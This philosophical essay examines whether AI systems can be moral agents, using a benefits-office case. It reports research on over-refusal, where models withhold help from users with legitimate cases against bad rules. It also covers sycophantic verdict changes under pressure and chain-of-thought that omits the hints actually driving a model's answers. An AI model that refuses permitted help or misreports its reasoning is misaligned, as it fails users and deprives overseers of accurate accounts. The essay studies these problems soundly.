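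Purves and colleagues wrote that their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality", which is more than they showed. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), two of them, Jenkins and Purves, conclude more modestly that programming machines to make moral decisions reliably will be seriously difficult whether or not the machines are conscious.

Defenders' best answer is to give up the claim of impossibility and return to Wittgenstein's pupil. Like him, a learning system has seen a finite number of examples, and many different ways of continuing would fit them all. People continue alike partly because they have similar bodies, needs and upbringings. A machine trained on their writing might agree with them on every familiar case and then do something no decent person would do in a new one, just as the pupil departs from the expected series after 1000. Dreyfus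 later raised a version of this worry about neural networks, which he thought would generalise as people do only if they shared the human sense of which things are similar.

Sparks adds that a system trained to predict human verdicts would copy the moral views of imperfect people at one time and place, and could not question those views. Moral views sometimes improve because people question a rule that everyone around them accepts.

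*Why machines cannot be moral* defends this view differently, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. Advice to forgive a dying father carries more weight from someone who has forgiven her own. This may be a good reason not to take such advice from a chatbot. The argument matters less for benefits claims, where a claimant should get the same decision whichever official handles the case.

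### How people decide when to break a rule

If the worry raised by defenders of this view is right, machines should do worst on unusual cases, especially those that call for an exception to a familiar rule. Sydney Levine and other psychologists have studied how people handle such exceptions.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) asked 407 people about jumping queues and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. The 25 scenarios were set in a deli, in airport security and outside a bathroom. In one, a customer had dropped his soup spoon and wanted another. In others, a diabetic customer urgently needed sugar, or a traveller's flight left in three hours. Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off it would make the person jumping and the people waiting, and what would happen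 if everyone in that situation did the same.

The share of people who approved of jumping the queue varied by degrees from one scenario to the next, which doesn't fit either of two possible rules. If people had applied the rule "don't jump the queue", nearly everyone would have said no every time. A more refined rule would let people through unless they wanted what the queue was for, so the man could have his spoon but not a sandwich. This would have split the scenarios into clear permissions and clear refusals. People's verdicts correlated most strongly with the rating about everyone doing the same.

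These results fit the view that people look past a rule to its purpose and consequences, but they do not establish that individuals judge without rules. If 60% of people approve of something, they could be following one simple rule and the other 40% a different one. Awad and colleagues did not treat their findings as evidence that morality cannot be codified, and went on to propose a formal model of the judgements for use in machines. They warned, however, that systems given explicit rules would fail on unusual cases, and that systems taught from examples would fail when an exception looked very different from anything in their training.

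*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested the language models of the time on cases like these. It used 148 short stories about three rules and took the majority verdict of human participants on each story as the right answer. The first rule was the one about queues. The second forbids interfering with other people's property. In its stories, a stranger offers a man money to do something to his neighbour's house, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. The researchers invented the third rule so that no model could have read about it. A summer camp bans "cannonballing" into the pool, in some stories because it splashes the children's art and in others because the noise distracts them. Participants judged whether a child could do it if a bee was attacking her, or if there was no art class that day.

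The models did badly on the F1 score, which penalises both missed exceptions and wrongly granted ones. Random guessing scored about 49, and InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored about 54. Nearly all of InstructGPT's mistakes came from refusing exceptions that people allowed. When the researchers asked it to explain its answers, it quoted the literal rule in 79% of cases without mentioning what was special about the situation. Its score rose to about 64 when they had it first answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose.

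This was four years ago, and it is weak evidence about current models. The philosopher Seth Lazar worked on machine ethics when such systems seemed hopeless to him, but in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* he now judges that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Although he agrees with the uncodifiability theorists that nobody can write rules to cover every situation an AI agent will meet, he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that developers therefore need to build systems that can recognise moral reasons and act on them.

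### Whether language models recognise a bad rule

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested whether LLMs would help people get around rules that do not deserve obedience. The rules fell into four groups. In some cases the authority had no right to make the rule, as when a flight attendant invents a ban on photographs. In others the rule was unjust or absurd, such as an arbitrary workplace ban on wearing red. Some rules were reasonable but applied unfairly, for example, retroactively or without any appeal. The rest were good rules from which the user had a strong claim to be exempt. The study also included a control group of good rules with no grounds for an exception. Its cases covered 19 kinds of authority, from governments to landlords.

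A language model wrote the 1,290 requests in the voice of ordinary users. Automated checks removed any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the user's method, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. Without being told which model had written each response, another model recorded whether the response gave the user usable help and whether it discussed the possibility that the rule might not deserve compliance.

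The models helped in 24.6% of the cases in which the rule no longer deserved to be obeyed, and in 4.2% of the control cases. They distinguished between the two, but still did not help most people who had a good case. Even when the researchers excluded requests for information that could be dangerous if other people had it, the models withheld help 59.6% of the time.

The models varied widely. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped in 7.7% to 10.8% of the cases involving undeserving rules, and letting the main model reason before answering made almost no difference. Grok 4 helped in 58% of these cases, but it also helped in 33.5% of the control cases, so much of its apparent good judgement was permissiveness. Claude and Gemini models were best at telling the cases apart. No model both helped with most of the bad rules and reliably refused to help with the good ones.

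The headline refusal rate of 75.4% includes responses that offered sympathy or explained how to appeal, because they did not give the user the requested help with breaking the rule. A sensible person might sometimes respond in the same way, especially to a stranger whose story he could not check. Pattison and colleagues did not put the requests to people, so nobody knows how often a human adviser would have helped.

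They also report that the models engaged with the case against the rule 57.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% in the control cases, and did so in more than half of their refusals. The 57.5% figure is probably too high, since human reviewers found that the judging model credited responses with engagement too readily. Engagement also only required treating the question as open, so a model that considered whether a rule was unjust and decided it wasn't still counted.

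Even with a lower figure, this pattern counts against the view that machines can only apply rules mechanically. Many of the models raised the considerations that a thoughtful person would raise and then declined to help. Lazar suspects that training models to obey their own rules makes them put too much weight on everyone else obeying rules, though the study did not test that explanation. If it is right, the models' refusals are poor evidence about whether they can recognise a justified exception, just as an official's refusals would be if his manager had forbidden him to make exceptions.

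### The missed deadline

People who think morality cannbe codified expect the fourteen-day rule to give the wrong result in some cases, as it does for the woman nursing her father. If her income has not changed, she still qualifies, and continuing her payments does not defeat the deadline's purpose. The office could also ask what would happen if everyone in her situation reported nineteen days late. It could probably cope with that, but it might not cope if everyone with some family trouble reported that late. Deciding which cases are enough like hers takes the kind of judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

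The tick-box for carers gives the right result in her case. It misses a man whose sister died the day before his report was due, and it lets through a man whose dying father has full-time nurses and who could easily have telephoned. The office can keep adding clauses, but it will usually discover that one is missing only after somebody has lost a month's money.

Her case is what Pattison and colleagues call a justified exception to a good rule. The models in their study helped with 22.7% of requests in that group, the lowest rate of the four groups. The comparison is imperfect, because those models were advising people who wanted to break a rule, whereas the office's LLM would be applying one. An official with the authority to make exceptions breaks no rule by making one, though how much of that authority officials should have is a separate question.

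The argument from uncodifiability therefore gives the office good reason to distrust the fourteen-day rule and some reason to watch the LLM closely on unusual cases, but it does not show that the LLM cannot judge them. On the run where the LLM writes kindly about her father and then suspends her payments, it still falls short of practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense, because he thought a practically wise person acts on what they see. He would have said the same of a caseworker who understood the letter and stopped the money anyway.

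## The view that moral agents act for reasons and answer for what they do

Most people think less of someone who does the right thing for a bad reason. Some philosophers build an account of moral agency on this. They hold that a moral agent can do what is right because of the reasons that make it right, and that it can answer to other people for what it does. Something can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, a dog that fetches help for its injured owner may act for something like a good reason, but people don't ask it to explain its actions.

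### Acting for the right reasons

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child who would not notice being cheated, because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant denied that his honesty has moral worth, which is the credit an action deserves when someone does it for the reasons that make it right.

Kant thought that only people who act from duty earn moral credit, so a man who helps others because he enjoys it earns none, which many readers find harsh. Kant also held that moral agents give themselves the moral law through their own reason, so someone who is honest only because a priest told him to be is obeying another person's will.

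Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, applies a similar requirement to machines. He argues that a moral agent must both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that artificial agents normally don't meet both conditions at once. They can give good moral answers by relying on human verdicts, but then they are deferring, like someone who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. Gudmunsen thinks artificial agents might escape this problem if they evolved, as simulated organisms do in artificial life research.

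Nomy Arpaly holds that people can deserve moral credit for an action without thinking about duty. Her example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wronging Jim's owner. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, even though he could not put it that way. Julia Markovits similarly holds that an action has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that justify it, whether or not the agent would have done right in other circumstances. She imagines a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him, and she thinks he still deserves credit for the rescue.

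That last point matters for chatbots, which developers commonly train with human feedback. People rank a model's responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the chatbot learns to produce responses the second model scores highly. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a chatbot trained this way tracks what the raters prefer rather than what makes a response right, since it would have given sexist answers if the raters had liked them. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

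But many people who oppose slavery would have approved of it if they had grown up among slaveholders, and this does not show that they oppose it to please their neighbours. Similarly, the raters' preferences explain how the chatbot came to avoid sexist answers, but they do not show what it responds to now, when nobody is ranking its answers. It may have learned to predict approval or to detect the insult itself. Semler's argument depends on the first, which the model's training does not establish.

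### What it takes to respond to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known theory of reasons-responsiveness in 1998 to explain the control a person needs to be responsible for an act. They ask what the process that led to the act would have done if the reasons had been different. A process is weakly responsive if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to do something else and act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that weak responsiveness is enough for both people and machines, and that current LLMs arguably show some of it already.

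Fischer and Ravizza came to require more than weak responsiveness to reasons. A man who would stop punching strangers only if they wore yellow hats is weakly responsive, because he would stop in that one situation. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require someone to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. They are more lenient about acting on those reasons, because weak-willed people are still responsible for what they do. They also require the process that leads to the action to be the agent's own. People make it their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame.

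The benefits office's fourteen-day rule fails this standard. The LLM might meet it, depending on whether its verdicts would change sensibly with the father's illness, the claimant's income and the purpose of the deadline.

### Answering to other people

In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through people's feelings about how others treat them. A woman may be annoyed if her neighbour breaks her window by accident, but she will resent him if he broke it to frighten her. Likewise, she will be more grateful to a neighbour who mended the window to help her than to one who did it to get a look at her jewellery.

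People stop resenting a neighbour who hurt them when they learn that he tripped. They also stop resenting someone who threw a stone, for a different reason, when they learn that he is two years old or severely deluded. In the second case they take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. Engineers normally take the same attitude toward a faulty risk score.

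People sometimes hold machines accountable. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by experimenters, judged a game and wrongly told the players that they had not found enough items to win. Many players became annoyed and argued with the robot, and 65% held it at least somewhat accountable. None of them held a vending machine accountable. The experiment shows how readily people blame a talking robot, but they may be mistaken to do so, just as they are when they blame a printer.

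Stephen Darwall adds that moral agents have the standing to make demands of one another. If the claimant tells an official that losing her benefit would make her miserable, she gives him the same reason she would give anyone who could help. If she demands a fair decision, she gives him a further reason that depends on her authority to make a claim on him. Darwall thinks an accountable being must be able to recognise this authority and hold itself to the demand.

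An LLM can write an excellent apology, but Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that LLMs do not own what they write as commitments. Suppose the office's LLM tells the claimant that her payments are safe until the doctor's note arrives, then stops them the next day because it kept no record of the conversation. She has good reason to be angry, but it is hard to say that the LLM has broken a promise. A memory would solve the practical problem, but Keshet would still deny that the LLM had committed itself to anything.

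### Soldiers who kill only legitimate targets

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument against autonomous weapons is that the weapons would not act for the right reasons, even if they could one day make moral decisions as well as people do. This argument does not depend on whether anyone can write morality down as a code.

Purves and colleagues ask readers to imagine a sociopathic soldier whom moral reasons never move. He kills only enemy fighters who are legitimate targets, but their legitimacy means nothing to him. A second example is a racist who hates the ethnic group most of the enemy belong to, and joins the army to kill them without being punished. He too obeys all the rules of war. Most people would want the army to send somebody else. Purves and colleagues conclude that a soldier's reasons for killing matter, and that an autonomous weapon would be like the sociopath. They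 think it could not act for reasons at all, because taking something as a reason requires attitudes that a machine does not have.

They call this objection weighty but not absolute. Better engineering would never remove it, but something else could outweigh it, for instance if the weapons behaved much better than human soldiers. Their example is a landmine that could tell fighters from civilians. They think it would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but that it would still be a moral improvement on a mine that kills whoever steps on it.

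If the clever landmine in the example cannot act for reasons, it is unclear whether it chooses anyone in a morally relevant sense. It may only sort people, in which case the reasons that matter are those of whoever laid it.

The racist soldier is also a poor comparison for an autonomous weapon, because his hatred repels people and the weapon has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue against Purves and colleagues. Real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, so a weapon that cannot do so may be preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones.

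The sociopath is a closer comparison. People may be uneasy about him because they doubt he would keep to legitimate targets for long, and that doubt is hard to put aside even when they are told to assume he would. Purves and colleagues can reply that armies already recruit some sociopaths by accident, and that recruiting them as a policy would be much worse. It does seem worse, but that may be because people doubt that sociopaths would keep to legitimate targets.

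### The responsibility gap

In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argued that nobody could appropriately be charged for the weapon's attack. Its programmers built a system that makes its own choices, so they did not control this one. The officer who sent it did not pick the target, and punishing the machine seems pointless.

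A responsibility gap is a harm that an automated system causes and for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004. He thought that learning systems create such gaps because their behaviour changes with experience, in ways their makers and operators can neither predict nor fully control.

One reply is that people can know that a system is unpredictable. A man who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground is not excused because he didn't know whom it would bite. Véliz, who thinks responsibility rests with the people who design, buy and supervise algorithms, could say the same of an officer or office manager who uses an unpredictable algorithm. This reply works well against reckless people, but less well when everyone tested the system carefully and had good reason to think it safe.

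For those cases, John Danaher discusses strict liability, under which commanders would be liable for improper harm whether or not they were at fault. Victims could then hold someone liable, but a careful commander would still not be blameworthy. Danaher also worries about scapegoating, because people who want to punish someone who deserves it may instead punish whoever is closest to the harm.

The Gradient article suggests blaming the robots. A useful military robot would need to register that it had done wrong and how badly, and to change its later decisions accordingly. The article calls this "machine guilt" and does not require it to feel like anything. It says such robots are a long way off. Darwall would presumably not be satisfied, since correcting an error is different from recognising that someone was entitled to complain about it.

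Institutions are often the best place to look for someone to answer for an algorithm's mistake. If the benefits office's LLM wrongly stops the woman's payments, the office can restore the money, apologise, explain what happened and change the system, even if none of its staff are to blame. Offices already have to do this when a letter goes missing between two departments that both followed the procedure. The woman is worse off if the office cannot find out why its system stopped her money.

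### When an argument changes a model's verdict

Suppose the LLM proposes to suspend the payments, and a clerk points out that the claimant still qualifies for them. The LLM agrees and continues the payments. It may have responded to the clerk's reason, or it may have given way simply because someone objected. The clerk could learn more by raising a bad objection just as confidently.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models distinguish helpful from misleading pressure. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and abandoned 32% of their right ones under misleading pressure. On moral questions, both figures were about 37%.

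This is weaker evidence than it looks. Without any pressure, the models agreed with the moral benchmark only 50.3% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than guessing. If they couldn't tell which answers the benchmark counted as right, they could hardly have used those answers to decide which pressure to resist. The pressure also contained no arguments, and most of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

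In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded to moral arguments. Each model gave its view of 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then read a persuasive argument for a different point on the scale. The models generally moved towards positions close to their own and resisted distant ones. Differences in how persuasive the arguments were explained little of this pattern. In another experiment, a position generally influenced a model more when the researchers presented it as the model's own earlier answer than when they attributed it to somebody else.

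The second finding is more troubling than the first. Resisting an argument for the opposite extreme can be sensible, particularly on a dilemma with no agreed answer. But who held a view earlier is usually not a reason to hold it, so a model that gives this fact much weight is responding to more than reasons.

People also change their moral judgments readily. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of a dilemma about a runaway trolley and then read a counterargument written by an LLM. About 32% reversed their judgment on diverting the trolley so that it killed one person instead of several, and about 37% reversed theirs on pushing a man into its path. Some of them probably gave in without being persuaded, but nobody would conclude that they cannot respond to reasons.

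Training a model to argue well does not solve the problem either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a model for good moral arguments. The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it still tended to side with users and to change its answer when someone reframed the question.

A single reversal is therefore weak evidence about whether the office's LLM responds to reasons. The evidence would be much stronger if the LLM changed its verdict when given good arguments and kept it when given bad ones, whoever was speaking. Fischer and Ravizza ask for roughly this pattern.

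### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

The office could also read the LLM's chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer, but this text can leave out what changed the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. They then count how often the chain of thought includes the hint in cases where the hint changed the model's answer.

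*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned one kind of cue in 59% of the answers it had switched but never mentioned another kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not have that training, mentioned no kind of cue more than 7% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions and found that the rate of mentioning cues ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These figures depend on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

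Young also found, by searching for keywords, that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but in only about 28.6% of their answers to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a mismatch of this kind in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. It counted a hint as influential whenever the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, so in some cases the model may have given the same answer without the hint. Still, a claimant who receives only the final letter can't assume that it contains everything the model considered.

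These experiments used questions about science and general knowledge, so they do not show how often models misreport their moral reasons. *Position* (2026) describes a check that would also work on moral cases. The tester changes the factor that the model called decisive and sees whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implied. If the office's LLM writes that it continued the payments because of the father's illness, the office can remove the illness from the letter and run the case again. If the LLM still continues the payments, the illness was probably not decisive.

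An inaccurate report does not prove that the model had bad reasons, or none. Huckleberry Finn would have explained his own conduct badly, and people often make up reasons after they have decided. Semler replies that people, unlike current AI systems, also give strong evidence that they can act on moral reasons.

### The officer who does a favour

Now suppose an officer continues the woman's payments because he used to play football with her brother, though he would have stopped a stranger's. She gets the result a thoughtful caseworker would have given her, but the officer deserves no moral credit for it. It is less obvious whether she has a complaint.

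The woman cannot complain about the money, and a person who is treated correctly for the wrong reason does not always have a complaint. A patient whose nurse gives the right injection only because she is paid to has lost nothing. But the benefits office owes its claimants a decision on the merits of their cases, and this woman received a favour. If the officer fell out with her brother, she might lose her payments next month. So she has a complaint, though she probably won't want to make it. The man behind her in the queue has a stronger complaint if his father is also dying and the officer stops his money.

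Semler thinks that when a machine makes a decision, people can no longer complain that the decision-maker wronged them. She imagines a manager who lets an AI system choose which of two employees to fire. If it chooses unfairly, the employee is harmed, but the system cannot have wronged her because it is not a moral agent. The manager may have wronged her by handing over the decision. Semler objects that this misplaces the wrong, because the employee wants to complain about the unfair firing.

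This is less convincing for the benefits office. The man's right to a fair decision is held against the office, so if it stops his payments unfairly, it violates that right whether it relied on an officer, a risk score or an LLM.

The man might even prefer the LLM. The officer is a moral agent, yet he ignored the only fact that should have mattered. An LLM that gave a dying father the same weight in both letters would have treated the two claimants alike, even if it did not act for moral reasons. The man could resent the officer in a way that would make little sense with the LLM, but he would still have to ask the office for his money.

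## The view that moral competence is a set of functions any system could have

Functionalists think a system is morally competent if it does everything that a competent moral reasoner does with the facts of a case, whether it consists of brain cells or software. Similarly, a clock can run on springs, quartz or falling weights, because all it has to do is keep time. Functionalists disagree about which functions moral competence requires, and the best-known early proposal for machines includes very few.

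### Mindless morality

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set aside the question of whether machines have minds, feelings or free will. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without being prompted, and adaptable if experience can change the rules by which it does so. They call an agent a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. This definition is much broader than the usual one, because it can include agents that no one could fairly blame.

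Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two hospital attendants, H and W, through a security camera. Both monitor a patient, make their own decisions about her care, and revise their methods when a treatment fails. H kills her and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine, but nothing on the recording shows which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if either is a moral agent, both are.

Whether something meets the three conditions depends on which facts about it an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders call this set of facts the level of abstraction. One of their examples is Menace, which Donald Michie made from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, he throws away the beads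 he picked. If the game is a draw, he puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and if Menace wins, with three more. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

Someone who watches one game cannot see Menace learn. Over a whole tournament, an observer sees its play improve, so at that level Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. An observer who can also see into the boxes finds that it follows a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level it is not adaptable and does not count as an agent.

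It is odd that Menace should stop being an agent when somebody opens the boxes. People might lose their agency in the same way if neuroscientists could ever write down every state of a brain and the rules that govern it. Floridi and Sanders reply that some levels serve a given purpose better than others, and that most people who use software never see its code. Because designers do see the code, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues against Floridi and Sanders that a program controlled by a table of rules that cannot change is not a moral agent at the designer's level, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

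### Whether this makes moral agency too cheap

The benefits office's risk score learned from old cases, but its weights have not changed since. If the office let it retrain itself every night on the latest files, it would be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It can also harm people, so Floridi and Sanders would have to call it a moral agent, even though it would still count the claimant's move to her father's flat against her. An email filter that learns its user's preferences would also qualify as a moral agent.

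Critics say that this makes it too easy to count as a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders answer by separating whether an agent was the source of some good or evil from whether it deserves praise or blame. They call the source "accountable", in a weaker sense than Véliz's or Darwall's, and keep "responsible" for agents with the right mental states. Parents tell a toddler that hitting is bad long before the toddler deserves blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although it is only playing a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did so anyway. Floridi and Sanders admit that their theory adds a great many new moral agents, and they call this its main drawback.

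In return, they think, people gain a way to deal with harmful software when they cannot find anyone to hold accountable. This can happen because large teams write modern programs, often from parts that other teams wrote. If the program itself is the source of the harm, people can monitor and repair it, disconnect it, or delete it. These steps are sensible, but they don't require calling the program a moral agent, since people do much the same with dangerous boilers.

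Their test of whether an agent is good also leaves the moral reasoning to people. An agent is good if all its actions stay within some limit and evil if any action breaks it. For an email filter, the limit might be losing at most one genuine message in a thousand. Someone has to choose that limit, just as an official at the benefits office would have to decide how many payments the risk score may wrongly stop.

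The theory can therefore identify which system hurt the claimant, but it does not cover whether the system took any notice of her reasons, a question that later functional accounts address.

### Companies

Companies offer better support for functionalism, because people hold them responsible even though a company has no consciousness of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options on the evidence, and has enough control to act on its judgement.

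List and Pettit use voting to show that a group's judgement can differ from a summary of what its members think. Suppose three people hear the claimant's appeal, and the rules let her payments continue only if she still qualifies and had a good excuse.

| | Does she still qualify? | Did she have a good excuse? | Should payments continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
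| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the outcome, it stops her payments, even though most members accept each of the grounds for continuing them. If it votes on each ground and then applies the rule, it continues her payments, even though Ben and Carol, who form a majority, would have stopped them. A panel that has to publish consistent reasons may still prefer the second procedure.

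List and Pettit also discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts convicted nobody. If only individuals can be responsible, a badly run company can leave a responsibility gap even if it uses no software.

The comparison with machines fails in an important respect, because companies consist of conscious people. Anna, Ben and Carol each know what it is like to be short of money, and any of them could be ashamed of a cruel decision. The panel reaches its moral judgement by combining the judgements of people who can already make them. The example therefore shows that a responsible agent need not have a mind over and above those of its members, but not that a system could make moral judgements if nobody in it had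 a mind.

People inside a company can also reject its purposes. Shareholders can vote to abandon the business its founders started, whereas designers usually set a machine's aims from outside. This difference is less firm, since engineers might build a machine that revises its own aims, and people's aims depend partly on an upbringing they did not choose.

### Testing whether the right considerations produce the answer

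In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors described in *Nature* how to test LLMs for moral competence. They define this as giving appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations, a definition that doesn't require a brain or feelings. They argue that evidence of competence would help people predict what a model will do and decide how far to trust it, and would justify describing the model in moral terms.

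A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, a worry that Joshua May and his co-authors call the facsimile problem. LLMs have trained on much of what philosophers have published about their favourite dilemmas, so a good answer may be close to recitation. As May explained to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, testers need adversarial questions, which the model has never seen and which reveal whether it is only guessing what people want to hear. One of the team's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

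The office could write a more ordinary version of the letter, in which the claimant is again nursing her dying father but mentions in passing that he pays her a full salary for it. A system that had learned only that officials forgive people with dying fathers would continue her benefit.

Haas and colleagues also want confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. One difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral decision at once, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but it usually isn't wrong if the lie is part of planning his surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The team therefore proposes test cases with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and others not.

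For example, the office could write versions of the claimant's letter that vary three relevant facts: whether her father is dying or has a cold, whether her income has changed, and whether she could have telephoned. It could also vary three irrelevant facts: the weekday, her first name and the colour of her ink. With two options for each fact, there are 2⁶ = 64 letters. They form eight groups of eight, and the letters within each group differ only in irrelevant facts. A competent system should treat all the letters in a group alike but treat at least some groups differently. A program that always continued payments would meet only the first requirement.

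The testers should repeat all this with different wordings and formats. In one cited study, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words.

This is a good design, but whoever writes the letters has to make a moral judgement about which facts are relevant. Most people would agree about the ink, but they might disagree about whether the claimant's earlier late report should count against her.

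Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve the last difficulty, moral pluralism. Morality varies between cultures and areas of life, and the same chatbot may advise people in Lagos and Oslo on whether a daughter should give up her job to nurse her father. The team suggests a global initiative may have to develop separate tests for different cultures. It would also have to decide what the tests should reward, because someone can know what a community approves of without being good at moral reasoning.

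Even a perfect score would leave doubt about whether the model's answers rest on the right considerations, because the 64 letters test only its replies, not what happens inside it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that a system can behave as if it had goals or social understanding without this settling whether it has moral competence. They use "agentic tool" for software that pursues, with some independence, goals people have given it, and the term does not imply moral responsibility.

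A functionalist can accept this warning and ask researchers to look inside the model as well. If they found that the father's illness really changed the verdict as it should, functionalists would say that nothing was missing, while Véliz would say that the model still did not care about the father. May told the UAB Reporter that current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

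### Knowing what is right and doing it

Lazar thinks more highly of current models, partly because he divides the capacity up differently. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and moral competence as the part that concerns moral reasons. His paper with Kilov and colleagues gave a less demanding definition of moral competence that did not mention reasons.

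Lazar calls recognising and understanding reasons analytical competence, and being disposed to act on them practical competence. A caseworker who understands the claimant's letter but stops her money anyway has only the analytical kind. Huckleberry Finn comes closer to having only the practical kind. Lazar adds that reasoning can even get in the way, borrowing Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" for a man who stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife rather than a stranger.

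Snoswell and colleagues make the same distinction and claim that LLMs understand morality far better than they act on it. They suggest that developers could use a model's understanding to grade its conduct during training, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Lazar admits that this is a bet, since people who want to become morally better rarely decide that they need advanced training in moral philosophy.

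He also separates competence in a single case from competence across many. In a single case, a model has to pick out the relevant features, connect them to reasons, and build a sound argument for a sensible conclusion. Lazar is increasingly confident that the best models can do this. He is less sure about what he calls global competence, which has three parts:

- Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question. The office's LLM fails if it continues the claimant's payments on one run and suspends them on the next.
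- Robustness means giving the same answer after an irrelevant change, such as a different colour of ink.
- Coherence concerns cases that differ in relevant ways. If the LLM excuses a woman who is nursing her father but not a man who is nursing his wife, it should be able to say why, or else change one of its verdicts.

Lazar follows Rawls, who thought people should adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to each other until they fit, so a coherent system can still revise its old verdicts. He values coherence most because an LLM can easily produce a plausible argument for either side of a single case. If its verdicts also fit together over hundreds of cases, its arguments are more likely to reflect what actually produces those verdicts, and people have some basis for predicting what it will do in a situation unlike any in its training.

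When an LLM's verdicts are inconsistent, it is unclear what is supposed to be morally competent. Suppose that each run of the office's LLM has a 70% chance of continuing the payments, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of 21 runs would continue them is then about 97%. Lazar wonders whether a fairly coherent moral agent might exist only when someone samples the model many times. This would be a kind of group agent, though he says that, unlike List and Pettit's group agents, it could not be reduced to individual agents. It would decide the claimant's case only if the office paid for the extra runs.

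Few people are coherent either, so Lazar may be asking more of machines than of human beings. He replies that courts, neighbours and ordinary moral feelings keep incoherent people's behaviour more or less acceptable, and that human limitations should not determine what we expect of machines. The reply is fair if the aim is to build a system that an office can trust. It would be a poor reason to deny that a machine is a moral agent, since most caseworkers would not meet the standard of coherence either.

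### Reasonable answers

Most researchers who test LLMs on ethics compare the models' answers with an answer key. Snoswell and colleagues found such comparisons in 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, which is the approach Lazar prefers. He starts from Rawls's view that people in a free society will go on disagreeing about deep moral questions, and he counts an answer as reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within the range that society accepts.

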